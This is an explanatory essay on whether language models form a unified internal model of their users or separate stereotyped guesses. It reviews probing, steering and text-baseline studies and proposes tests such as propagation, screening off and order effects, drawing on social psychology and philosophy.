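# Whether language models hold one unified model of the user or separate stereotyped guesses

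## What a language model infers about the person it is talking to

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adapt their replies to what a user has told them and what they infer about the user. From spelling, topic and tone, a model can infer a user's age, gender, education, expertise, beliefs or intentions. Each such property is an attribute, and the user model is whatever inside the language model carries these inferences and affects its replies. It is an open question whether the user model is a coherent picture of a person, as the name suggests.

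In an invented example, a user writes, "My shift ends after the last bus and Mum can't keep picking me up. Is it worth getting a car?" The assistant recommends a small used car, paid for in cash to avoid the cost of a loan. It warns that insurers charge drivers under 25 the most, and adds that other people at the warehouse might split the cost of petrol. The user gave no age, job or income, but the reply fits only a young warehouse worker who is short of money. A 52-year-old anaesthetist who never learned to drive and lives with her mother could have sent the same message.

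The model may have formed a single picture of the user as a young, low-paid warehouse worker and based all its advice on that. But it could have given the same reply by guessing youth from "Mum", warehouse work from "shift" and a tight budget from the bus, without connecting the three guesses.

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, proposed a name and a definition for this behaviour. In implicit personalization, a model infers the user's background from the way a question is put and then tailors the answer to that background. Their example is "What color is a football?" The American spelling points to an American user and a brown ball, while "colour" points to a black and white one. Write B for the inferred background and Y for the response. Personalization occurs if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

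P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where "do" means setting the background by intervention. Jin and colleagues judged that nobody could yet find B inside a large model and set it directly. They proposed rewriting each question in another group's style, keeping its meaning, and comparing the answers.

A difference between the answers shows that the cue matters, but not quite that the model inferred "American", since it might have learned only that "color" and brown footballs turn up in the same texts. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes better evidence. After a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model quotes the dollar's exchange rate against the euro and also gives Paris when the user asks for "the capital". An inference that affects the answers to several unrelated questions looks more like an attribute than a word association.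 But the example involves only one attribute, so it doesn't show whether an inferred nationality affects an inferred age or income.

The behaviour is also uneven across groups. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints of a particular race, gender or age group, such as a food or a hobby, and then asked for five films. Hints of a Black user or of a child shifted the recommendations in all five models, but hints of a White user shifted them in none. The models may have inferred nothing from the hints of a White user, or their default recommendations may already have been based on one. The recommendations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Yan and colleagues also looked inside the models. They found that the size of an internal difference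 between hinted and neutral conversations often tracked the size of the shift in recommendations.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which updates it. The numbers at any layer are the model's activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes them as vectors that represent the current context, from which the remaining layers compute the next token. If the model infers that the user is under 25, the activations should contain some trace of that by the time it begins the sentence about insurance.

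A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from those numbers. Suppose a layer held only three numbers per token (real models have thousands), and after one user's message they were 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5. A linear probe has one weight for each number, say 2, 1 and −1, and a threshold, say 0.5. It multiplies and adds:

2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.2) + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.9.

The sum is above the threshold, so the probe's output is "under 25". For another user, with activations 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 0 and the output is "25 or over". Researchers train the probe's weights without changing the language model. They run many conversations with users of known age through the model, save the activations, and adjust the weights until the sums put as many users as possible in the correct age group.

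Early probing research focused on grammar. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length from a layer. They add that the field still has to think carefully about what the presence of information proves. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is there, not that the model uses it. With user attributes, it is easy to mistake one for the other. If a message contains the word "Mum", the activations encode the message, and a probe could learn to link "Mum" with youth even if the model doesn't.

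Steering tests directly whether the model uses this information. A researcher changes the activations while the model is running and observes how the reply changes. In the toy example, the researcher adds half of the probe's weights (1, 0.5 and −0.5) to the second user's activations, which become 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1. This raises the probe's sum from 0 to 3, and the later layers use the altered activations. If the reply now warns about young drivers' premiums and did not before, this direction in the activations can influence advice that depends on age. Researchers can also find a steering direction without a probe, by subtracting the average activations for one group of examples from the average for a contrasting group.

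In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) steered models toward a demographic group by adding a multiple of a probe's weights. As they raised the multiple, the answers referred to the user's group more and more, until they broke down and consisted only of the group's name. Steering can show that a direction affects the reply, which a probe alone cannot, but strong steering may produce behaviour that the model would never produce without it.

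### Truth, self-report and revealed belief

Claims about what a model "knows" of its user can refer to three different measurements. The truth is who the user is, usually according to a survey. Self-report is the answer the model gives when asked about the user. Revealed belief, as Choi and colleagues call it, is the attribute value that the model's replies presuppose, even if the model never states it. In the earlier example, the anaesthetist is 52. The model's self-report might be "I have no way of knowing your age," but its revealed belief is that the user is under 25.

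A model's refusal to say which group a user belongs to is poor evidence that it has inferred nothing. Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated users who talked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a group but never named the group. When the user then asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", none of the three models tested named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The researchers had suspected that safety training would make models refuse such questions. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

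The story is not perfect evidence either. A festival has to belong to some culture, so the request may have forced the model to make a choice it had not already made. Choi and colleagues found a related problem with gender. When they asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

Choi and colleagues argue that a user model must include the model's false inferences, because the purpose of studying it is to explain the replies. The model warned the anaesthetist about premiums for the under-25s, for example, and a description of her true age would not explain that warning. Including false inferences also changes how a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, should be scored. Choi and colleagues trained one and tested it on real conversations from people who had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder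 matched the users' actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly, but it matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Some of its apparent errors about actual gender may therefore be correct readings of the model's own mistakes.

They also caution that a decoder might not be the model's "true" representation of the attribute, even if it predicts the replies and steering through it changes them. They allow that a "true" representation may not be well defined.

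### From written records to unprompted inference

Computer scientists built user models by hand long before language models existed. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Grundy kept an explicit record of each user, with an attribute, a value, a confidence rating and a justification for every entry. Most entries came from stereotypes, which Rich defined as clusters of characteristics. For example, someone who knows only that a person is a judge will assume the person is probably over forty, well educated and fairly affluent, until something shows otherwise.

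The justifications let Grundy find its errors. In Rich's sample session, a man describes himself in a list of words that includes "Jewish", and Grundy infers, among other things, an interest in religious questions. It suggests a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. He turns it down, so Grundy asks about its reasons one at a time (the depth of character, the romance, the politics, the religion) until he confirms that religion does not interest him, and then it revises that entry.

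Later writers wanted a user model to be more than a list of entries. Wahlster (1988), in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, defined it as a store of explicit assumptions about the user, and made the component that manages it responsible for keeping them consistent. If a student believes that San Francisco is the capital of California and then accepts a correction, the system must delete the old belief from its record of the student. Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, went further and argued that separate facts about a user are not a model unless they relate to one another, or to the system's general knowledge, in a way that supports predictions. She noted that even Grundy's categories made no strong assumptions about how one characteristic causes another.

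Language models infer personal attributes of the people whose text they read, even though nobody built a component to do this. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained models do this, and found that anonymizing the text did not effectively protect its writers. For a 2024 post, *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of a set of dating profiles. It got the writer's gender right 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and education 79%, where always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 50% and 60%. It did badly on sexual orientation, scoring 67% when always guessing the most common answer would have scored 93%.

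Those researchers had asked the model to guess about the person who wrote a text, who may not be a chatbot's user. The post itself raises the possibility that training a model for conversation gives the current user a special role. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied chat in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, and showed users a chatbot's inferences about them as they typed. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) disputes that the accuracy of their probes shows that the chatbot has a user model.

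*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the older term "user model" but defines it more loosely, as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. These inferences need not be consistent or affect each other. Wahlster's definition required that coherence, but under this one, experiments have to determine whether it exists.

The result matters to users. Suppose the anaesthetist writes back that she is 52. The warning about young drivers will probably disappear, but the advice to pay cash and share lifts with the warehouse staff may not. If the model holds its inferences separately, she has to correct each one, and she can only correct those she notices. When she asks about savings next week, the model may assume she has a low income without mentioning it. If the inferences are connected, one correction may repair the others.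 It may also introduce a new error, for instance if "52 and living with her mother" leads the model to conclude that she has lost her job.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's decision to refuse a request depends partly on the intent it infers, and that changing the inferred intent changes the decision even when the request stays the same. If a pharmacist asks about lethal doses and mentions her job, she corrects the model's guess about her occupation. Whether she gets an answer may depend on whether that correction also changes the intent the model infers.

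## Four accounts of what the model holds, and what each predicts

Whether the anaesthetist's correction also fixes the advice about money depends on how the model's inferences about her are connected. A stereotype can link many attributes consistently, so the contrast between a picture of her as a person and a handful of stereotyped guesses is too coarse. A young warehouse worker who is short of money and gets lifts from her mother is a coherent character, even though she isn't the user. Rich's stereotype of a judge was coherent in the same way.

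It takes four accounts to cover the main possibilities. Suppose again that the user writes back to say she is 52.

In the separate-guesses account, the model infers each attribute from its own cues, and none of these inferences affects the others. So when the user corrects the model about her age, only the advice that depends on her age changes.

On the group profile account, the model does link attributes, but only through what is typical of a social group. An age of 52 moves the user from the group of young shift workers to the group of middle-aged ones, so the model's other guesses shift to whatever is typical of that group, perhaps grown-up children and a small pension.

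An individual model combines all the evidence about one user into a consistent picture. It keeps the lifts from her mother, because she mentioned them, and has to reconcile them with her being 52. If she adds that she is an anaesthetist, the model also drops the assumption that she has a tight budget, since the bus was the only evidence for it.

According to the account of on-demand answers, the model has no standing picture of the user. It has the text of the conversation and makes a new inference from it for each question. It infers the user's age when she asks the question about a car and her income when she asks about savings the next week, and the two inferences might not fit the same woman.

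This last account is about when the model draws its inferences, while the other three are about how the inferences depend on one another, so mixtures are possible. A model could work out a group profile again at every question, or link age to income but leave religion unconnected to either.

### Gender, income and a law-firm partner

A small invented example shows what a link between attributes amounts to. Nothing in the conversation so far bears on the user's gender or income. To keep the arithmetic short there are two genders and two income bands, and the link is stronger than any real one is likely to be. Two models assign these probabilities:

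| Combination | Linked model | Unlinked model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, low income | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Woman, high income | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Man, low income | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Man, high income | 0.4 | 0.25 |

In both models the user is a woman with probability 0.5 and has a low income with probability 0.5. A probe for gender and a probe for income would give the same two readings in either model, and more accurate probes would not help, because the models differ only in the combinations. Mutual information measures that difference. It is the average amount, in bits, that learning one attribute reveals about the other:

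I(gender; income) = Σ p(g, i) × log₂ [p(g, i) / (p(g) × p(i))]

For the linked model, the mutual information between gender and income is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. For the unlinked model it is 0. It would be 1 bit if gender completely determined income.

Now the user mentions that she is a woman. In the linked model, the probability of a low income rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the unlinked model, it stays at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

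Averages over many replies can hide a link in the same way. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read 56 students a list of someone's traits that left open whether the person was warm or cold. Taken together, their impressions looked fairly neutral. But students who inferred that the person was warm also tended to choose the other favourable traits, while those who inferred "cold" tended to choose unfavourable ones, so Asch called the neutral average "largely a statistical artifact". If a language model writes a hundred stories about the user, and half the characters are women and half are poor, the researcher still has to count how many of the women are poor. The linked model would give about 40 out of 50. The researcher must also interpret that count carefully, because once the model has written "she" in the first line, that word becomes a cue for the rest of the story.

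The user then adds that she is a partner in a law firm. Suppose that 2% of partners have a low income, among women and men alike. Her job then carries all the information about her income that her gender could have supplied:

P(low | woman, partner) = P(low | man, partner) = 0.02.

Given the specific fact, the group-level cue adds no information. An individual model should therefore give 0.02, and still give 0.02 if the user turns out to be a man.

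A group profile may not. Suppose it contains a typical woman and a typical law-firm partner, but nothing about how the two combine. A simple way to merge them is to multiply odds. The odds of a low income start at 1 to 1. "Woman" multiplies them by 4 (0.8 against 0.2), "man" multiplies them by 0.25, and "partner" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The results are:

- woman and partner: 4 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%;
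- man and partner: 0.25 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.005, a probability of about 0.5%.

Both figures are low, so a single reply to either user could look sensible. But the woman is still about fifteen times as likely as the man to have a low income. The ratio of her odds to his is 16, the same as before anyone mentioned a job. Screening off would have reduced it to 1.

The example yields four tests. No single one of them separates all four accounts:

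| Test | Separate guesses | Group profile | Individual model | On-demand answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation: learning one attribute changes related ones | No | Yes, along stereotyped lines | Yes, as far as the evidence supports it | May vary with the question |
| Screening off: a specific fact makes a group-level cue irrelevant | Trivially, as gender never affected income | Only if the profile covers the combination | Yes, where the fact settles the matter | May vary with the question |
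| Order: the same evidence in another order gives the same result | Yes, if each guess weighs its cues evenly | Not if the first group sticks | Yes | Yes, if each answer weighs the whole text evenly |
| Joint and single answers agree | Yes, with no link in the joint answer | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

### Propagation

To test propagation, a researcher changes only the evidence about one attribute and measures the inference about another. If the inferences form a coherent whole, the effect runs in both directions. In the linked model, learning that the user is a woman raises the probability that she has a low income, and learning that the user has a low income raises the probability that the user is a woman to 0.8. A one-way association from "woman" to "low-paid" would produce only the first effect.

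Asch's best-known experiment had this design. Ninety students heard that a person was intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious, and 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". They then chose further traits from pairs of opposites. Asch wanted to know whether an impression is just the sum of its parts,

impression = a + b + c + d + e,

which is the human counterpart of separate guesses. He compared this with two rivals. In one, a general good or bad feeling about the person shifts every trait the same way, which psychologists call a halo effect. In the other, which he favoured, people perceive the traits in relation to each other. The one-word change altered the choices for generosity, happiness, humour and several other traits. It had little or no effect on honesty, reliability or seriousness, and a halo should have shifted those too.

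A language model could also show a halo effect. If it rated users on a single scale of sophistication, its estimates of their income, education and expertise would all rise together, and a researcher who measured only those three might mistake this for a unified model of the user. The test therefore also needs attributes that should not change with those three.

Later work supports Asch's design better than it supports the lesson textbooks drew from it, that warmth matters most in impressions of people. A preregistered replication with 1,023 participants, also called *Forming Impressions of Personality*, did not find this. Of those who saw "warm" in the list above, 19.5% ranked it the most important trait, while 55.3% chose "intelligent". The weight of warmth depended on the traits around it, as Asch himself had argued. The replication also notes that replacing any good trait with a bad one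 will probably make the whole impression worse, so the changes in his students' choices are weaker evidence for his theory than they seem.

Propagation does not show that the inferred gender changed the inferred income. The word "woman" may be a direct cue for low pay as well as gender, in which case a model with separate guesses would also move to 0.8. Editing the inferred gender inside the model, with the text unchanged, can distinguish these two explanations. The move to 0.8 is correct if 80% of the women in the relevant population have low incomes and the model knows nothing else about the user. A well-calibrated group prior becomes a mistake only when the model keeps relying on it despite better evidence.

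### Screening off

That better evidence is the business of the second test. The researcher states the specific fact, varies the group-level cue and checks whether the inference still moves. In symbols, the job screens gender off from income if

P(income | gender, job) = P(income | job).

The odds ratio from the example measures the degree of screening off, from 16 for none to 1 for complete. It can also fall below 1 if the model assumes that a woman who made partner is exceptionally successful and so earns more than a male partner. Something similar can happen in people. In *Individuating Information Can Intensify and Reverse Implicit Stereotypes in Person Perception*, Rubinstein and Jussim (2019) examined whether information about a person can reverse an implicit stereotype as well as strengthen it.

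Psychologists have long disagreed about how people combine group and individual information. *Social categorization* (Freeman, 2024) describes influential models in which one dominant category, such as race, activates stereotypes that then bias impressions, memory and behaviour. One of these models, from *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (Fiske and Neuberg, 1990), places impressions on a continuum by how much the perceiver uses the person's particular attributes. If language models are similar, the difference between a group profile and an individual model may be one of degree, and the remaining odds ratio would show where a model falls on the continuum for a given pair of attributes.

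Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense of People*, argue that people weigh stereotypes, traits and behaviour all at once, without giving categories priority. They had published this theory the year before. It treats each possible conclusion about a person as an element, and connects the elements with positive or negative constraints of different weights. For instance, "loving" supports "kind" and conflicts with "hateful". The perceiver accepts some elements and rejects others to satisfy the greatest total weight of constraints. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general, but a simple network can approximate it by passing activation between the elements until the values settle.

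Their theory explains an awkward result about screening off. Kunda and two colleagues told people about a construction worker or an accountant who had not reacted to an insult. The behaviour cancelled the stereotype about aggressiveness, so the two men seemed equally unaggressive, but people still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or curse. Thagard and Kunda argue that the behaviour contradicted "aggressive" but left "working class" untouched, and that punching and cursing are also linked directly to class. A researcher testing a model's inferences about the law-firm partner must therefore test each one separately. Her job should remove the effect of gender on the model's estimate of her income, but not on its medical advice, where there is good reason for an individual model to keep it.

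A more serious difficulty is that a group profile can pass the test if its groups are fine enough. If the model has a ready-made entry for "female law-firm partner", it will give 2% without combining anything. Surprising combinations are therefore more informative than familiar ones. Thagard and Kunda discuss an example from Kunda, Miller and Claire (1990), a carpenter with a Harvard degree. The two stereotypes conflict, and people resolve the conflict by inventing an explanation, such as that the carpenter is a member of the counterculture who turned down a professional career. *Causal reasoning and social-category combination* calls attributes "emergent" if they belong to the combination but to neither stereotype, and describes them as typical of combinations that clash. A language model that averaged the two stereotypes would produce someone of middling income and education. If it instead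 inferred a rejected career, and that affected its advice about pensions or politics, this would be much better evidence of an individual model. It would not be conclusive, since the training text may well contain Harvard-educated carpenters.

*Measuring the Impact of Multiple Social Cues* (Klein and Sherman, 2024) shows, for research on people, that a single judgement cannot reveal how much each cue influenced it. Suppose someone rates Bob, a Black man who is smiling but behaving in a somewhat threatening way, as threatening. The rater may have given more weight than usual to the stereotype, more to the behaviour, or less to the smile. People can also rely more on the stereotype and the individual facts at the same time, although many theories assume that using one more means using the other less. To separate the two influences, researchers need to vary the group cue and the individual fact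 independently.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) includes some of what such a design needs. It uses people's votes on the website Debate.org to compare how much a person's demographics, such as age or religion, and their earlier stances each help a language model predict their beliefs. To test screening off, a researcher would supply the earlier stances, change only the demographics and see whether the predictions changed.

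Klein and Sherman also criticize network theories like Thagard and Kunda's for being flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of results. The same criticism would apply to calling a language model's user model "individual" without first using real figures to state what it should infer. If female partners earn less than male partners, a ratio slightly above 1 is correct, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean the model had not used that evidence.

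### The order of evidence

Someone who updates by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusions about a user whether the user says "I'm a woman" and then "I'm a partner", or the reverse. Reordering the statements and comparing the results tests whether a model does the same. A model that assigned the user to a group at the first cue and then fitted later facts into that group would give different results for the two orders.

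People fail this test too, because the order in which they hear someone's traits affects their impression of that person. Asch read one group the list "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and read another group the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly described an able person with some faults, and the second described a person whose faults held back his abilities. When he gave both versions to another 24 students, 14 reported that their impression had changed.

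Asch took order effects as evidence for a unified impression, which is a problem for the test. He reasoned that a sum should be the same in any order, so the early words must have changed how people understood the later ones. His argument is not conclusive, because a weighted sum would also depend on order if listeners paid less attention to the later words. But it does show that order effects are poor evidence for separate guesses, since a user model can be highly connected and still depend on first impressions. Passing the test is also weak evidence of connection, because separate guesses that weigh their cues evenly would pass too.

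The order of facts can also carry information. If a user writes "I'm 25" and later "sorry, I'm 52", the model should use the later age, and swapping the two statements should change its answer. The test therefore works only with facts whose meaning does not depend on their order.

Asch also found that students had more trouble combining traits they had first attributed to two different people. He described one person with the first three traits on the list and another with the last three, then revealed that both were the same man. Of 52 students, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the halves seemed to contradict each other. Only 9 of the 24 students who heard all six traits together did. A language model that learns about a user's work in one conversation and her family in another could face the same problem, so a test that supplies all the facts in one message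 may overstate how well the model combines them across conversations.

### Joint and single answers

The last test compares questions about one attribute with questions about several at once. If a model gives 0.5 for "woman" and 0.5 for "low income", its answers for the two combinations that include "woman" must sum to 0.5, and so must its answers for the two that include "low income". The linked and unlinked models both pass. A model would fail if it instead gave 0.3 for a low-income woman, 0.3 for a high-income woman, 0.1 for a low-income man and 0.3 for a high-income man. These sum to 1, but they imply 0.6 for "woman" and 0.4 for "low income", so no single set of beliefs lies behind all the answers.

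Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, describes having been in this condition himself. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these but never all three together. He says his beliefs were in fragments that came into action in different situations, never all at once. When he noticed the conflict, he came to believe that both ran northeast to southwest.

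Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn this idea into a way of describing a mind. They replace a single list of beliefs with an access table, which records what information is available to someone in each kind of situation. In their example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Her table needs one row for recognizing faces and another for producing sketches. It would be wrong to call her unsure about the beard, because she never hesitates. Saying that she believes both things is also inadequate, because the same description would fit a second witness who picked beardless men and drew bearded ones.

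A language model's picture of its user could appear split in the same way. It might put the user's age in the fifties when asked directly, yet suggest a gift for a student when asked what to buy the user for a birthday. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent such a state of mind as a family of probability assignments, one for each choice situation, and argue that rationality often calls for thinking that makes the family more unified. Similarly, a language model might pass a test when it reasons at length before replying but fail it when it answers at once.

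We would expect a model that made each inference afresh to give answers that disagree, but disagreement does not prove that it works this way. The questions may differ in what they suggest, as a question about presents suggests young people. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but considers the picture of information stored in separate fragments "a crude simplification". Agreement does not prove that the model holds a standing picture of the user either. Every fresh inference starts from the same conversation and passes through the same network, so answers produced on demand could agree perfectly. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly does not care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand.

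### Whether there is a true user model to find

This raises a doubt Choi and colleagues allowed for, that a model's "true" representation of a user attribute may not be well defined. If the warehouse and the printer deliver the same books, it is not obvious what the dispute between the accounts is about. Elga and Rayo discuss two attitudes to the parallel problem for people. A realist holds that there is an objective fact about which access table describes a person. The alternative is to treat the table as a theoretical model and judge it by how fruitful it is.

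Choi and colleagues take a practical view. They ask for consistency, meaning that the attribute a decoder reads from the activations matches the model's revealed belief, and for control, meaning that changing the decoded attribute changes the replies to match. They argue that being able to predict a model's behaviour across a wide range of such counterfactuals is enough for most purposes.

That reply is good, and it also works for the question about unity, because the four accounts predict different behaviour under intervention. But only some interventions can tell the accounts apart. Choi and colleagues define both criteria for one attribute at a time, so a model with only separate guesses could satisfy them for every attribute. They also often keep only conversations in which the model's answers to different follow-up questions agree. This gives cleaner data for training a decoder, but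 it discards the disagreements that would point to on-demand answers.

Interventions can distinguish a stored model of the user from inferences made afresh for each question. A researcher can alter the language model's activations after the user's message but before it receives any question. If one such edit changes the later advice about insurance, savings and presents in a consistent way, the model had already stored something about the user that all three answers used. If only changing the user's words affects the advice, fresh inference is more plausible, though the researcher may have edited the wrong place. The model might also do something in between, storing partial conclusions as it reads and combining them only when a question requires it. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) refers to evidence that "lookbacks", in which the model retrieves information from earlier in the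 text, play a key part in how language models track beliefs.

Elga and Rayo say that an access table should have enough rows to account for what a person does, but few enough to remain a systematic description, so the number of rows is not a matter of taste. A table with a row for every situation would just list the person's behaviour. For a language model, a single row that predicts its replies on every subject would be a unified user model, whether the picture of the user is individual or stereotyped. Two or three rows, say one for health and one for money, would be a fragmented user model. If each new question needed its own row, positing a user model would no longer explain any of the replies.

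## What probes of the model's activations show

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reported evidence in 2024 that a chatbot's activations contain information about the user. It studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot made by Meta, and four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

Few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, each written to display one user attribute. For example, they instructed the models to write a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender. After the user's last message, the researchers added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained linear probes on the activations at the final token. On conversations not used in training,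 probes at the best layers had accuracies of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status.

The added sentence is close to a question about the user's gender, so the first set's scores are also consistent with the account of on-demand answers, in which the model infers gender only at that point. The researchers also trained a second set, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's message with nothing added. These scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

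They also used the control probes to steer the model. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward each of two contrasting groups and asked GPT-4 which reply belonged to which group. GPT-4 matched the replies correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed there were no direct flights when steered toward low socioeconomic status.

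*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to several open models and framed it as a causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. In every model tested, the user's attributes in the text changed the probe readings, and editing the activations changed the replies. Across 120 requests, the edits affected the replies in the same way as stating the attribute in the prompt. This is good evidence that the directions affect the replies, though a stricter test would copy the exact change that one text produces in the activations into a run with another text.

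Their probes, trained only on synthetic conversations, also identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. That is more impressive than a higher score on role-played conversations, because quirks of the role-play are unlikely to help with Reddit comments.

### How much the wording alone predicts

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well a classifier could do without the model. *How High Is 0.6?*, which Pranjal Garg published in October 2026, rescored the 2024 probes against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a limited description of the input, such as the words it contains. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

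U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a target T that varies on a scale, the floor is the proportion of its variance that the limited description O explains, 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T). The ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. But a probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative.

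For user attributes, the floor is a text baseline, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the wording alone. Garg's classifier used n-grams, which here means single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters. It had no language model behind it and learned only from the role-played conversations:

| Attribute | Text baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
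| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes, which followed the added sentence, all fall within the baseline's interval, and the control probes all fall below the baseline's central estimate.

Gender gives the reading probes their best result. With the ceiling set to 1, the share of headroom recovered is

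U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg reports the share of headroom as 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures. The probe's lead amounts to only about ten of the 480 conversations in the validation set. If the true floor were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, the share would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, the share would be zero. For education, the reported share is −0.24. The shares are unstable because there is so little headroom, so Garg relies on the raw comparison.

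The activations can add information to the words even when the share is negative, because they may have lost some of what the words contained and gained something else. Conditional probing allows for this by giving one probe both the words and the activations and measuring how much it improves on the words alone. Dividing that improvement by the headroom gives a second share, which in theory is never lower than U.

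The text baseline undermines the argument from accuracy, but it does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, because a model that inferred gender would do so from the same words. The role-played users wrote in ways meant to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the accuracies cannot show whether the model represents it internally. The baseline also does not affect the steering results, since a word-counting classifier cannot change a reply.

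The 2024 study also argued that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But the probes read only the final token, where the activations must first collect information from earlier words. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the later layers only gathered those words and inferred nothing about the person.

The n-gram classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Training and testing the probes on the same two sets of conversations would leave them much more room to outperform the classifier. In a similar test, probes for truth trained on statements about which number is larger scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations,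 while a baseline using only the wording scored 0.49.

Headroom can also disappear when even the full text reveals little about the target. That may happen in real conversations, where people aren't trying to show their age or income. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on about 34,500 English conversations from two collections, all from people who had reported their own attributes. They measured success by macro F1, which counts every group equally regardless of size. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the best scores were only around 0.40 with all groups included, and around 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

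These probes were scored against the user's true attributes, so a probe that correctly read a mistaken inference by the model would be marked wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* instead trained probes to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. These probes reached a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.72 on a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts, while probes trained on explicit cues transferred poorly to the same conversations. The two studies used different attributes and data, so their scores are not directly comparable. The second result also needs a text baseline, since an n-gram classifier might predict the model's answers too.

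### Using one probe to check another

Even a probe that passed all these checks would not show whether the language model has one unified model of the user. In the earlier example of gender and income, each probe gives the same reading whether or not the two attributes are linked. The role-played conversations cannot settle the question either, because each is labeled for only one attribute. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each attribute in their work on stereotypes, but they included a "no information" class, which helps to distinguish a guess from the absence of one.

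Cross-attribute probing uses the probes together, for example to run the propagation test on activations. The test looks for a cross-attribute change, which is a shift in the other readings when only the evidence about one attribute changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closest to this test. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activations for novices' sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from the average for experts' sentences. Then they gave three open models work questions from 20 professions, followed by a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activations at the last token pointed in the expertise direction.

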